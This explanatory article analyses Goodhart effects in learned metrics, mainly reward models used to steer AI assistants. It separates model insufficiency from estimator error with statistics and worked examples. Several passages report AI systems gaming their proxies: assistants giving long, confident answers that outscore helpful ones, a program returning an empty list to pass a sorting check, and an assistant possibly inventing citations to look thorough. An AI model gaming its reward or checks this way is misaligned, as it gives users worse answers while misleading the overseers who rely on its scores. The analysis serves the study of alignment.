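# Model insufficiency and estimator error as sources of Goodhart effects

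## Goals, proxies and learned metrics

A Goodhart effect is a failure caused by optimising a measure instead of the goal it stands for. Such effects are named after the economist Charles Goodhart and occur in areas as different as school examinations, monetary policy and the training of AI systems. Often the measure is a prediction of the goal, made by a statistical model fitted to data. The prediction can be wrong because the model is too simple for the true relationship (model insufficiency) or because there were too few data to estimate the model accurately (estimator error). Either error can be small in the range the data cover and large in the range an optimiser reaches.

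### An assistant and its reward model

Suppose a developer wants its AI assistant to give helpful answers. Paying people to judge every answer would cost too much, so the developer collects a limited set of comparisons in which annotators see two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. It uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a numerical score. When a user asks something, the assistant drafts perhaps 64 answers, and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest.

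This last step is best-of-N sampling, with N = 64. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) describes it as competitive and perhaps the simplest way to optimise a proxy. With WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that browsed the web to answer questions, the best-of-64 version outperformed a version trained by reinforcement learning, possibly in part because making 64 attempts let the system visit many more websites.

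Developers usually turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r, and that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the rewards are equal, the annotators split evenly. A lead of one point gives A 73% of the votes, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. Nobody observes r itself. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) therefore assumes that the developer has only a stand-in for the hidden reward, calibrated on a finite number of comparisons.

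Developers also use reward models in reinforcement learning, which changes the assistant itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They normally add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) restates the exact solution to this penalised problem, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to one. A large β keeps the assistant close to the starting model, and as β shrinks, probability concentrates on the answers the reward model scores highest.

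### The general set-up

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the situation in terms that apply to both a central bank and an assistant. A decision-maker, called the regulator, wants a system to be in a state s with a high value of the goal G(s), but does not know enough to act on G. The regulator therefore uses a proxy M(s), also called a metric, and permits only the states with M(s) ≥ c, where c is a threshold it sets. In the assistant's case, a state is an answer, G is how helpful the answer is, and M is the reward model's score. Best-of-N works like a self-adjusting threshold, since the highest-scoring of 100 answers is usually near the top 1% of scores.

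A learned metric is a proxy made by fitting a function from some class to examples labelled with the goal or ranked by it. Reward models are learned metrics. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) mention citation counts as a proxy for good science in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Citation counts are not a learned metric, because nobody fitted them to examples.

Annotators can prefer an answer that is not helpful, so their preferences are already a proxy for helpfulness, and the reward model is a proxy for those preferences. OpenAI set aside the gap between helpfulness and preferences to study the gap between preferences and the reward model. Experimenters commonly do the same by replacing the annotators with a "gold" reward model, whose scores they define as the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this method, and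 Aouad and colleagues use a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label data for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The arrangement is artificial, but it lets experimenters measure G at every level of optimisation, which they cannot do in any deployed system.

### Three grades of Goodhart effect

In a paper on British monetary policy for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in July 1975, Goodhart observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant similarly say that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between the goal and its proxy collapse. This definition covers outcomes of very different severity. We can distinguish them by writing the metric as the goal plus a discrepancy, M = G + ξ, and tracking the average of G among the states that still pass as the threshold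 on M rises.

In the mildest case, the goal keeps rising, but by less than the metric. Suppose G and ξ are independent and normally distributed around zero, and the goal's variance is three times that of the discrepancy. At a high threshold m, the average goal among the survivors is then about three quarters of m, and the rest is discrepancy that happened to be positive. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the general factor, (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a and b are the variances of goal and discrepancy and c is their covariance. The factor is below one unless the covariance is strongly negative. They call this case benign because the goal grows without limit, even though the correlation between G and M among the survivors shrinks towards zero. The shrinking correlation need not be alarming, because the surviving values of M lie close together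 far out in the tail, so the remaining variation in G can have little to do with them. Majka and El-Mhamdi treat correlation as a first check, but the regulator cares about the average goal.

In the next grade, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call weak Goodhart, the average goal levels off, so more optimisation is useless but does no damage. In their example, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution. If the average discrepancy is 0.1, the metric of a state with goal g exceeds a threshold m above 1 with probability e^(−10(m − g)). Raising m cuts this probability by the same factor for every g, so the mix of good and bad states above the threshold doesn't change, and their average goal stays at 0.90 however high m is.

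In the worst grade, the goal falls while the metric keeps rising. The range of pressure over which this happens is called overoptimisation. It can arise when large discrepancies are most common where the goal is low. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct such a case, with an exponentially distributed goal and a discrepancy whose extreme values are much more likely than under a normal distribution. A very high M then almost certainly reflects a huge discrepancy, which indicates a small G. With a tail exponent of 3, for example, doubling a high threshold for M cuts the average goal to about a quarter.

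RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes language model training runs that look healthy because the reward keeps rising, while separate evaluations of the assistant peak and then decline. The model may, for example, give long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. The same reward model was useful earlier in the run. Whether a metric is benign or harmful therefore depends on how hard somebody is optimising it, and any statement about the metric has to include this.

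### Measuring optimisation pressure

In best-of-N sampling, the number of candidates N is the obvious measure of how much optimisation has been applied. Reinforcement learning has no N, so comparing methods requires a measure that applies to any change from a starting distribution of outcomes to an optimised one.

The density ratio is how many times more likely an outcome is after optimisation than before. Its largest value limits how much optimisation can raise the probability of outcomes on which the metric errs. Keeping only the top 1% of outcomes makes each of them exactly 100 times as likely as before. For best-of-N, the ratio never exceeds N. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves this by considering a random pick from the N candidates. The pick follows the starting distribution and has a 1/N chance of being the one that best-of-N selects,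 so an answer's starting probability is at least 1/N of its probability under best-of-N.

The other quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of the logarithm of the density ratio, taken over outcomes from the optimised distribution. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For the 1% threshold it is log 100, or 4.61 nats. For best-of-N the usual formula is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

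The formula can be derived from each answer's position u, the share of the starting distribution that scores below it. If there are no ties, u is uniform under the starting distribution, so the density of the best of N draws, N·u^(N−1), is also the density ratio. Its logarithm is log N + (N − 1)·log u. For the winner, log u averages −1/N, so the log ratio averages log N − (N − 1)/N. This is 1.40 nats for 10 candidates, 3.62 for 100, and about 8.0 for 8,192.

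Best-of-N is limited because the KL divergence from the original model grows slowly with N. OpenAI reported in 2022 that reinforcement learning, on tasks such as summarisation, typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-N would need around 60,000 candidates per question to reach the same divergence.

Many papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better answer certain, which gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as the number of samples N increases. The gap is small when the N draws are unlikely to include repeats, which is guaranteed if N² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below one. At N = 8,192, this condition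 requires every answer to have a probability far below one in 67 million. Long free-form answers may well meet it, but one-word answers will not.

KL divergence can also be small when the density ratio is very large, because KL is an average and the density ratio can be read as a worst case. Suppose an optimiser puts 1% of its probability on an answer that the starting model would give once in ten billion tries, and leaves everything else in proportion. The KL divergence is 0.17 nats, less than that of best-of-2, but the density ratio for that answer is a hundred million. If the reward model is wildly wrong about that answer, the small KL is little reassurance. Two methods can also behave differently at the same KL. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed more KL than best-of-N both to raise the gold score and to overoptimise.

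### Four mechanisms

Before his paper with Manheim, Garrabrant had proposed that proxies break under optimisation in at least four ways. He illustrates them with basketball in *New paper* (2018), his summary for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

- **Regressional.** Selecting for a high proxy also selects for the difference between proxy and goal. Height helps in basketball, but the best player at the time stood 6'3" (1.91 m), and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well.
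- **Extremal.** Extreme values of the proxy may occur only in circumstances unlike those in which anyone observed the relationship. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11" (2.72 m), owed his height to a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all.
- **Causal.** Changing the proxy does nothing for the goal if the proxy does not cause it. A person who wants to be taller, and notices that good players are tall, gains no height by practising basketball.
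- **Adversarial.** Once people know which proxy counts, those with other aims will work on the proxy. Aspiring professionals can lie about their height.

The regressional mechanism is the least dramatic. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, it is also impossible to avoid, because any inexact metric diverges from the goal in its upper tail. It can operate together with the extremal mechanism. If a very tall man plays basketball worse than his height would predict, part of the shortfall may be ordinary regression and part may be due to a medical condition.

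Only the regressional and extremal mechanisms arise from selection alone. The causal mechanism needs a regulator who intervenes in the system, and the adversarial one needs a second party with its own aims. Best-of-N involves neither. Drawing more answers changes which answer the user sees, but not how helpful each answer is or what score the reward model gives it. Much the same holds for reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model, provided the assistant cannot tamper with the scorer. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for this case by noting that selection pressure may also take the form of a shift in probabilities towards some region of states. Model insufficiency and estimator error belong with the regressional and extremal mechanisms because both are faults in the scoring function that exist before anyone optimises it.

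## What model insufficiency and estimator error are

The term "model insufficiency" comes from Manheim and Garrabrant, who divide the extremal mechanism in two. In a change of regime, the metric is right for the region people have observed, but the goal behaves differently in the region the optimiser reaches. In model insufficiency, the goal follows the same relationship everywhere, and the metric only approximates it. The approximation is good at the start and gets worse as selection moves away. They write such a metric as

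M = G(s) + G′(s),

where G′ is an error that depends on the state s (the prime is only a label, not a derivative). Their formula for the regressional mechanism instead adds a random draw from a normal distribution.

For example, suppose the goal depends on one quantity x, perhaps an answer's length relative to the average, and follows the curve G(x) = x − 0.1x³. All the examples have x between −1 and 1. The cubic term never exceeds 0.1 in that range, so the examples lie almost on a straight line. If they are spread evenly, the best straight line is 0.94x, which accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the goal. Its error G′ is 0.1x³ − 0.06x, which is at most 0.04 within the range. At x = 4, the line predicts 3.76 but the goal is −2.4, an error of 6.16. Manheim and Garrabrant give the same kind of example from machine learning, in which someone assumes a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order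 terms are small in the observed region, and selection then moves to where those terms matter.

### What the original passage rules out

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the error in model insufficiency comes from simplification and inaccuracy, not from a fundamental "inability to build an sufficiently accurate estimator". This seems to contrast overly simple models with scarce data, which is odd because they also say that scarce data can cause model insufficiency. Slightly earlier, they give two reasons somebody might have simplified a proxy, either of which can lead to model insufficiency: a preference for a simpler measure, or too few observations to uncover the true relationship. Their conclusion also lists limited data alongside overly parsimonious models as a cause of extremal effects.

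The sentence can still be read that way. In statistics, an estimator is a rule for calculating an unknown quantity from a sample, and its accuracy normally improves as the sample grows. The polynomial example also fits this reading, because a straight line stays straight however many data points there are. On this reading, a shortage of data may explain why somebody chose a simple model, but the simple model produces the error.

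On the other reading, the sentence contrasts model insufficiency with the noise in regressional Goodhart. The paper calls the regressional effect the "most fundamental" one because it is unavoidable, so "not a fundamental issue" would mean that somebody could have built a better model. Elsewhere, the paper uses "estimator" to mean the metric itself, which may be correct only in certain regions. Manheim's later writing also supports this reading. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) attributes regressional inaccuracy to noise such as measurement error, and defines model insufficiency as the omission of factors that dominate the system's behaviour after optimisation. Neither definition mentions sample size. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, a post about the joint paper, Manheim describes regressional Goodhart as unavoidable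 when somebody optimises a fixed, imperfect metric without constraint, and extremal effects as "less unavoidable" mistakes.

The second reading fits the text better, although the sentence is too brief for us to be sure. It makes the paper's "model insufficiency" broad enough to include errors due to scarce data. The formula M = G + G′ does not help separate the two sources, because an error due to scarce data is also a fixed function of the state once the fitting is over. For example, if a line fitted to twenty noisy examples comes out as 1.00x instead of 0.94x, the extra 0.06x is the same every time we score the same x. To distinguish a function class that is too simple from too little data, we need definitions from statistical learning theory, which studies how well functions fitted to a sample predict new cases.

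### Four functions and three errors

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the standard definitions, which compare four functions. L(f) is the average error of a function f over the whole distribution, rather than on a sample.

- The unrestricted optimum, f*, has the lowest L of all functions.
- The best-in-class function has the lowest L within the model class.
- The best function on the sample is the member of the class with the lowest average error on the data the developer actually has.
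- The returned function is the one that training produces, which may not be the best on the sample, because training is approximate.

The excess error of the returned function is L(returned) − L(f*), which is the sum of three differences:

- approximation error = L(best in class) − L(f*)
- estimation error = L(best on the sample) − L(best in class)
- optimisation error = L(returned) − L(best on the sample)

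"Optimisation" here means training the metric, not the later optimiser's search for states that the metric scores highly.

In a numerical example with the same curve, the model class is straight lines through the origin. The developer has twenty noisy labels, and the slope that best fits them is 1.00. Training starts from a slope of zero, raises it step by step, and stops early at 0.96.

| Function | In the example | Average squared error against the goal |
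| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted optimum | x − 0.1x³ | 0 |
| Best in class | 0.94x | 0.00023 |
| Best on the sample | 1.00x | 0.00143 |
| Returned by training | 0.96x | 0.00036 |

The approximation error is 0.00023, the estimation error is 0.00120, and the optimisation error is −0.00107. Optimisation error can be negative, although Maier and colleagues state that none of the three can be. Their claim is true of the other two. The function that does best on the sample fits the sample's noise as well as the goal, so training that stops before reaching it can end with a function closer to the goal. Developers often stop training early for this reason.

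Older accounts have only the approximation and estimation terms, and many equate these with bias and variance, including the survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008). *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) calls the two pairs qualitatively similar but not the same, and Brown and Ali (2024) study the relation in detail in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*. Approximation error depends on the best function in the class, while bias depends on the average of the functions a developer would get by repeating the whole fit on many samples. Suppose the developer always shrinks the fitted slope by a tenth as a precaution against noise. The average slope falls to about 0.85 and the bias rises, but the approximation error stays the same because the best function, 0.94x, is still in the class.

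### The unlimited-data test

For a Goodhart effect, average error is not enough. An optimiser picks particular outcomes, and an outcome such as x = 4 may have no weight at all in the training distribution. But the functions themselves have values everywhere, so we can compare them at any single point. Let M be the metric the developer has, and M∞ the one that the same procedure would return with unlimited data from the same distribution. Then at every state

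M − G = (M − M∞) + (M∞ − G).

The difference M − M∞ is the estimator error, and M∞ − G is the model insufficiency. If the developer lets training finish and gets M = 1.00x, the metric is wrong by 6.40 at x = 4. Estimator error contributes 0.24 of this and model insufficiency contributes 6.16. An error is estimator error if unlimited data from the same distribution would remove it, and model insufficiency if it would not.

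The test has two terms where the statistical decomposition has three, so error from imperfect training has to be counted under one of the two. It counts as model insufficiency if training would get stuck on a poor function even with unlimited data, and as estimator error if it would disappear as data accumulated.

"The same distribution" in this test means the one the training examples came from. Maier and colleagues instead measure error over the situations a system meets after deployment, so they count a biased sample as a source of estimation error. This is reasonable for their purpose, which is to argue that trained models never fully satisfy their objectives, but it would blur the distinction here. Suppose optimisation spreads x evenly between 0 and 4. The best line through the origin for that range is almost flat, at 0.04x. Their definition would count the gap between 0.94x and 0.04x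 as estimation error, though no number of examples between −1 and 1 would close it.

The word "misspecification" can cause similar confusion. Statisticians use it when the model class does not contain the true relationship, which is one form of model insufficiency. Maier and colleagues use it for a training objective that fails to express what the developer wants.

### When the procedure decides the answer

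In practice, the hardest part of applying the test is deciding what counts as "the same procedure". For example, a developer might have twenty labels whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. As a rule of thumb, each fitted coefficient adds the noise variance divided by the number of labels to the average squared error, which is 0.0005 here. A line through the origin has one coefficient and an approximation error of 0.00023, so its expected error is about 0.0007. Adding a cubic term removes the approximation error but adds a second coefficient, which brings the expected error to 0.0010. The line is the better choice until the developer has about 44 labels. *Statistical Learning Theory* describes the same trade-off in general terms. Small classes tend to have low estimation error and high approximation error, and large classes the reverse.

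This developer's line is a sensible choice for x between −1 and 1, but it will still be off by about six points at x = 4. If the choice of a line is final, unlimited data would only settle the slope at 0.94, so the error is model insufficiency. But if the developer uses software that chooses the polynomial's degree again as labels arrive, unlimited data would lead it to add the cubic term and recover the goal exactly, so the same error is estimator error. This case makes Manheim and Garrabrant's passage awkward, because they mention proxies that somebody simplified for lack of observations. The test gives different results for the two developers because more labels will eventually correct the software's metric but will do almost nothing for a metric whose form nobody intends to revisit.

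Regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients that discourages a model from fitting noise, can likewise cause either kind of error, depending on whether the penalty's relative weight shrinks as the data grows. Suppose the developer minimises the average squared error plus 0.05 times the square of the slope. With unlimited data the fitted slope is 0.82 instead of 0.94, and the difference is model insufficiency, because the class contains a better line that the procedure never picks. If the developer instead adds the square of the slope to the total squared error over all examples, the penalty's relative weight is 1/20 with twenty labels and 1/2,000 with two thousand. With two thousand labels the slope is back to 0.94, so any distortion the penalty caused with fewer labels was estimator error.

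### Large neural networks

Model insufficiency can occur even when the model class contains the goal. Maier and colleagues cite mathematical results that support the conjecture that large neural networks can represent almost any goal, but note that arbitrary precision requires infinitely large models. Whatever its size, a network given unlimited examples between −1 and 1 can learn the curve perfectly only in that range. Infinitely many functions match the curve there and differ from it at x = 4, and the examples don't favour any of them. The choice depends on the training method, which often favours simpler functions. If the network learns a function that is wrong at x = 4, the error is model insufficiency, because unlimited data from the same range will not correct it.

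Maier and colleagues' example is an image classifier that learned to associate foliage with insects, because the insects in its training photographs usually sat on leaves, and so may fail to recognise an insect on an unusual background. Whether this is model insufficiency depends on the photographs. If none of them shows an insect anywhere else, more photographs from the same source will not help, and the error is model insufficiency. If one in ten thousand shows an insect on a bare wall, unlimited data would in principle correct the classifier, and the error is estimator error. The distinction may matter little to the developer if the correction would take a hundred million photographs.

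*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes a similar case with reward models. Suppose longer answers are better only up to some length, but they are always better in the training data, so the reward model infers that longer is better without limit. More comparisons of the same kind might correct this inference if the data occasionally includes answers past that length, but they cannot if it never does. So looking at the network alone is not enough to classify its error.

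### Noise, missing features and wrong labels

Annotators' mistakes are a source of estimator error if they are random and cancel out on average, since with unlimited labels the fitted function would be the same as without them. They still add to the measured error. The lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* point out that even a correctly specified model's prediction error can't fall below the variance of the noise. If the mistakes have a standard deviation of 0.1, a perfect metric would show an average squared error of 0.01 against new labels. That is more than forty times the approximation error of the straight line, so a developer could easily mistake the line for a perfect metric.

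A missing feature can look like noise. Suppose a reward model cannot check whether the sources an answer cites exist. Among answers it scores equally, some have real sources and others do not, so the goal varies in a way its inputs don't predict. Statistical learning theory also treats this variation as noise, because the unrestricted optimum can be any function of the inputs the model receives, but cannot use other information. A reward model could therefore have zero excess error and still misjudge nearly every answer. Measured against the goal, this error is model insufficiency, since more comparisons with the same inputs would not remove it.

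Labels that measure the wrong thing are a separate case. If annotators consistently prefer a confident tone to a correct answer, unlimited labels will make the reward model learn that preference more precisely. By the test this is model insufficiency, because the procedure settles on a poor member of the class. But the name fits badly, because a richer class would only reproduce the annotators' preference more faithfully. Manheim counts it as model insufficiency when a model's own incorrect feedback reinforces its mistakes, and gives an example from the writer Cathy O'Neil. A system predicts more crime in areas with a high concentration of minorities, the police send more officers there, the officers find more crime, and the developers retrain the system on the new figures. Each round adds data that confirms the original assumption.

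Hand-written graders are not fitted to data, so even unlimited data would not improve them. Manheim cites a list of failures compiled by Victoria Krakovna, which includes a program that was given the task of sorting a list and returned an empty list, which counted as sorted. A grader that checks only whether the items are in order will accept this. The omission does no harm with programs written in good faith, which rarely lose items, but a search over all possible programs is not limited to those. The omitted requirement is what Manheim means by a factor that dominates after optimisation. This is model insufficiency in the broad sense, although the "model class" here is only the single rule somebody wrote.

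### Change in regime

Manheim and Garrabrant treat change in regime as separate from these. In their formula, the goal equals M + x when the metric is at or below some value a, and M + y when it is above a (x and y are constants, and this x is unrelated to the x of the curve). In one of their two wind examples, instruments read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were designed for, so the relationship between measured speed and wind damage changes above that speed. In the other, the instruments work properly, but the relationship between wind speed and height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Somebody who learned the correct relationship for lower altitudes could still be wrong above the layer.

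Unlimited data from below the boundary would not remove either error, so neither is estimator error. A richer class fitted to the same unlimited data can remove the error caused by too simple a class, but not the error caused by a change in regime. For example, a cubic fitted to the curve between −1 and 1 gives the right answer at x = 4. Now suppose the goal follows the same curve up to x = 2 and then drops by three points because of something that happens only beyond x = 2. Examples below 1 contain no information about the drop, however rich the class. The developer would need observations from beyond x = 2 or another source of knowledge, such as the manual that states an instrument's maximum wind speed.

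The boundary between the two is less clear than the examples suggest. A curve with a drop is still a single function, and a model class that allows drops contains it, so whether the relationship "changes" at x = 2 or always had a drop there is partly a matter of description. A typology that Mateusz wrote up at the research group Convergence Analysis draws the line by time. In a learning failure, the agent has learned the wrong relationship. In a transfer failure, it learned the right one, but that relationship no longer holds when the agent acts. Model insufficiency and estimator error are both learning failures here, and a change in regime is a transfer failure. When discussing mistakes about causal structure, however, Mateusz calls the distinction unimportant for the post's purpose, since the agent needs a model that is right for the future in either case. Ignoring the distinction may be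 fine when deciding whether to trust a metric, but how to repair the metric depends on which failure occurred.

### Each source can produce either mechanism

Estimator error and model insufficiency differ in whether more data would remove the error. This distinction is separate from the one between the regressional and extremal mechanisms, which concerns where the optimiser meets the error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Garrabrant, relates the difference between those mechanisms to the one between interpolation and extrapolation, that is, between predicting inside the range of the data and outside it. Estimator error therefore should not be equated with the regressional mechanism, or model insufficiency with the extremal one.

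Estimator error can appear in both places. A reward model trained on few comparisons will overrate some of 64 ordinary answers and underrate others, and picking the top score favours the overrated ones, which is a regressional Goodhart effect. The same shortage of data produces the slope of 1.00 instead of 0.94. The resulting error grows from 0.06 at x = 1 to 0.24 at x = 4, which is outside the range.

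Model insufficiency is easiest to see at extremes, as with the line at x = 4, but it can also act like noise among ordinary candidates. Manheim and Garrabrant describe such a case, which they call "ignored additional cause", where the metric depends on both the goal and another factor X that the regulator has overlooked. In the assistant's case, X might be how polished an answer is, if the score rises with both polish and helpfulness. They say that if X is distributed like the error the regulator already expected, it only makes the regressional problem worse. If it is distributed differently, there is model insufficiency, and if it contains some nonlinearity, there is a change in regime.

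They also allow the reverse, in which the overlooked factor affects the goal but not the metric. They treat the two cases together, but selection affects them differently. When polish raises the score, selecting high-scoring answers also selects for polish, so the score overstates their helpfulness. When an overlooked factor such as citation accuracy affects only helpfulness and is unrelated to the score, selecting high-scoring answers leaves that factor at its average. The regulator misses some excellent answers, but the score does not overstate the average helpfulness of the ones selected. However, if very high scores go together with bad citations, perhaps because the assistant invents sources to make its answers look thorough, the overlooked factor causes an extremal failure.

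Demski and Garrabrant regard the regressional mechanism as the easier one to beat, because a decision-maker can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores by the error it expects. This works for either source if there are examples from which to estimate the error. There are examples between −1 and 1, where the error is at most 0.04, but none at x = 4, where the error is 6.16. A discount based on the smaller error would be of no use at x = 4.

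### Whether extrapolation is a Goodhart effect

When Garrabrant first proposed the four mechanisms, one reader objected that extrapolating beyond the range of the data is not a Goodhart effect. Garrabrant had used the example of sugar, which humans evolved to like in an environment that contained little of it. The reader thought that our ancestors' taste for sugar was a good guide, and that people who now eat too much are applying it outside its range. The reader wanted to keep the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where the proxy or the goal stays within its familiar range but the two still diverge, as when artificial sweeteners separate sweetness from calories.

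Garrabrant agreed that a mismatch between training data and later circumstances is not always a Goodhart effect. He replied that it is one when somebody's optimisation makes the proxy large and so changes the circumstances, because the optimisation has then caused the failure. This fits the definition he later published with Manheim, and it seems more useful than the narrower one. The narrower definition would exclude the reward model that favours ever longer answers, even though the developer's own selection produces the unfamiliar lengths.

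*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* would instead narrow the category by excluding regressional effects. It doubts that the original law was about them, and considers any natural definition that includes them very broad. This is a fair point about Goodhart's own remark. But regressional and extremal effects can come from the same fault in the same metric, and a definition that covers only one would include or exclude that fault depending on how far the optimiser went.

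Garrabrant's criterion excludes some errors that are as large as those a Goodhart effect would produce. Suppose the developer of the straight-line metric gains customers who need very long answers, with x around 4, and uses the metric to predict their satisfaction. The prediction will be too high by 6.16, just as it would be if best-of-N had selected those answers. But nobody chose the answers for their scores, so the error is model insufficiency without a Goodhart effect.

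## How each error grows as optimisation leaves the data

Between −1 and 1, a straight line is nearly as good a metric as the true curve, G(x) = x − 0.1x³. To see what happens further out, suppose the optimiser can choose any x from −1 up to a limit, which is higher for stronger optimisers and is at most 4. The lower end is fixed at −1 because the goal rises again far to the left, reaching 2.4 at x = −4. As before, the developer's examples are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and each label is the goal plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

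### A straight line beyond the data

The best line, M = 0.94x, rises everywhere, so the optimiser always picks the largest x it can reach. This increases the goal at first, because the goal's slope, 1 − 0.3x², stays positive up to x = √(10/3), or about 1.83, where the goal peaks at 1.22. By x = 2.54 the goal is back to 0.90, its value at the edge of the data, and by x = 3.16 it is zero. At x = 4 it is −2.4, the lowest value in the optimiser's range, while the line predicts 3.76.

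A check just outside the data would not reveal the problem. At x = 1.5 the goal is 1.16, higher than anywhere in the training range, and a developer could easily take this as a reason to go further. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal failures harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply as a system is scaled up. The curve here bends smoothly, but the developer still cannot detect the peak from the metric, which rises at the same rate on both sides of it.

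The standard error of the prediction doesn't reveal the problem either. With 100 labels, the fitted slope has a standard error of 0.017, so the prediction at x = 4 has a standard error of 0.07. Statistical software would report a 95% interval of roughly 3.6 to 3.9. With 10,000 labels, the interval would be a tenth as wide, around the same wrong value. The calculation assumes that the relationship is a straight line, so the standard error includes estimator error but not model insufficiency.

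### The right curve with too few labels

Now suppose the developer fits ax + bx³ instead. This class contains the goal (a = 1, b = −0.1), a case statisticians call realizable or well specified. There is no model insufficiency, so any remaining error is estimator error.

We can calculate its size at any x. Let A be the matrix with rows (1/3, 1/5) and (1/5, 1/7), which are the averages of x², x⁴ and x⁶ over the training range, and let v be the pair (x, x³). The variance of a least-squares prediction at x is the noise variance divided by the number of labels n, times vᵀA⁻¹v. Multiplying this out gives

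variance = (0.01/n)(18.75x² − 52.5x⁴ + 43.75x⁶).

The bracket is 10 at x = 1, the edge of the data, and 166,060 at x = 4. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 129 times as large at x = 4 as at x = 1.

| x | Goal | Line, 0.94x | Error of the line | Standard error of the cubic, 100 labels | Standard error of the cubic, 10,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
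| 1 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 1.83 | 1.22 | 1.72 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 2.82 | 2.52 | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| 4 | −2.40 | 3.76 | 6.16 | 4.1 | 0.41 |

The developer would need about 1.7 million labels to predict the goal at x = 4 as precisely as 100 labels allow at x = 1.

The harm from these errors depends on where they send the optimiser. With 100 labels, the standard error of b is 0.066, which is large compared with its true value of −0.1. If the estimate of b is one standard error too low, the fitted curve typically peaks at x = 1.44. The optimiser stops there, where the goal is 1.14, only slightly below its maximum. If the estimate is one standard error too high, the fitted curve peaks at about x = 3.07, where the goal is 0.17. The second error leaves the goal about fourteen times as far below its maximum as the first, because it takes the optimiser further from the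 data.

In about 6.5% of samples of 100 labels, b has the wrong sign and the fitted curve rises without end. In about 11% of samples, including these, the curve is still rising at x = 4, so the optimiser ends up at the same point as it would with the straight line. With 10,000 labels this practically never happens, and an error of one standard error in b causes a loss of about 0.002.

### Why the two errors grow alike

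The line's error is 0.1(x³ − 0.6x). The expression in brackets is the part of x³ that a straight line cannot fit in the training range, and it grows from 0.4 at x = 1 to 61.6 at x = 4. An error in the cubic coefficient b is multiplied by the same expression in the prediction, because least squares adjusts the slope a to offset that error as well as it can within the data. With 100 labels, the typical error in b is 0.066, which gives a typical prediction error of 0.066 × 61.6, or 4.1, at x = 4.

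Distance from the data therefore magnifies the error from a missing term and the error from a badly estimated term by the same factor. More labels reduce only the estimation error. The two errors are equal when the standard error of b is 0.1, which happens at about 44 labels. At that point the cubic becomes the better choice inside the training range and, because the factor is the same for both errors, also the better predictor at x = 4.

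However, a worse predictor can be the better metric to optimise. With twenty labels, the line is off by about 6.2 at x = 4, and the cubic typically by 9.1. But optimising the line leads to x = 4 in every sample, while optimising the cubic leads there in only about 29%. Because x = 4 is the worst point available, the cubic cannot lead to a worse outcome than the line and usually leads to a better one.

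Manheim and Garrabrant say that a limited range makes the exact form of a relationship harder to detect, even if the relationship is the same everywhere. In this example, the developer needs about 175 labels before b is two standard errors from zero. If the examples lay between −2 and 2, the developer could estimate b equally well with one sixty-fourth as many labels.

### More flexible classes

A developer might choose a more flexible model class to guard against model insufficiency, but this increases estimator error, especially far from the data. Suppose the class also includes a term in x⁵, whose true coefficient is zero. With 100 labels, the extra term increases the standard error from 0.03 to 0.05 at x = 1 and from 4.1 to about 250 at x = 4. Each further odd power multiplies the standard error at x = 4 by about 60.

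*Stable extrapolation of analytic functions* (2016) attributes the bad reputation of polynomial extrapolation to a noise term that grows exponentially in this way. The paper chooses the polynomial's degree to balance this term against the error from using too low a degree. It also finds that, if we know only how smooth the function is, more accurate samples help less the further we extrapolate. At the edge of the data, the error is proportional to the inaccuracy of the samples. Further out, it falls more slowly as the samples improve, and at a certain distance even very accurate samples can't limit the error, because the function could go to infinity there.

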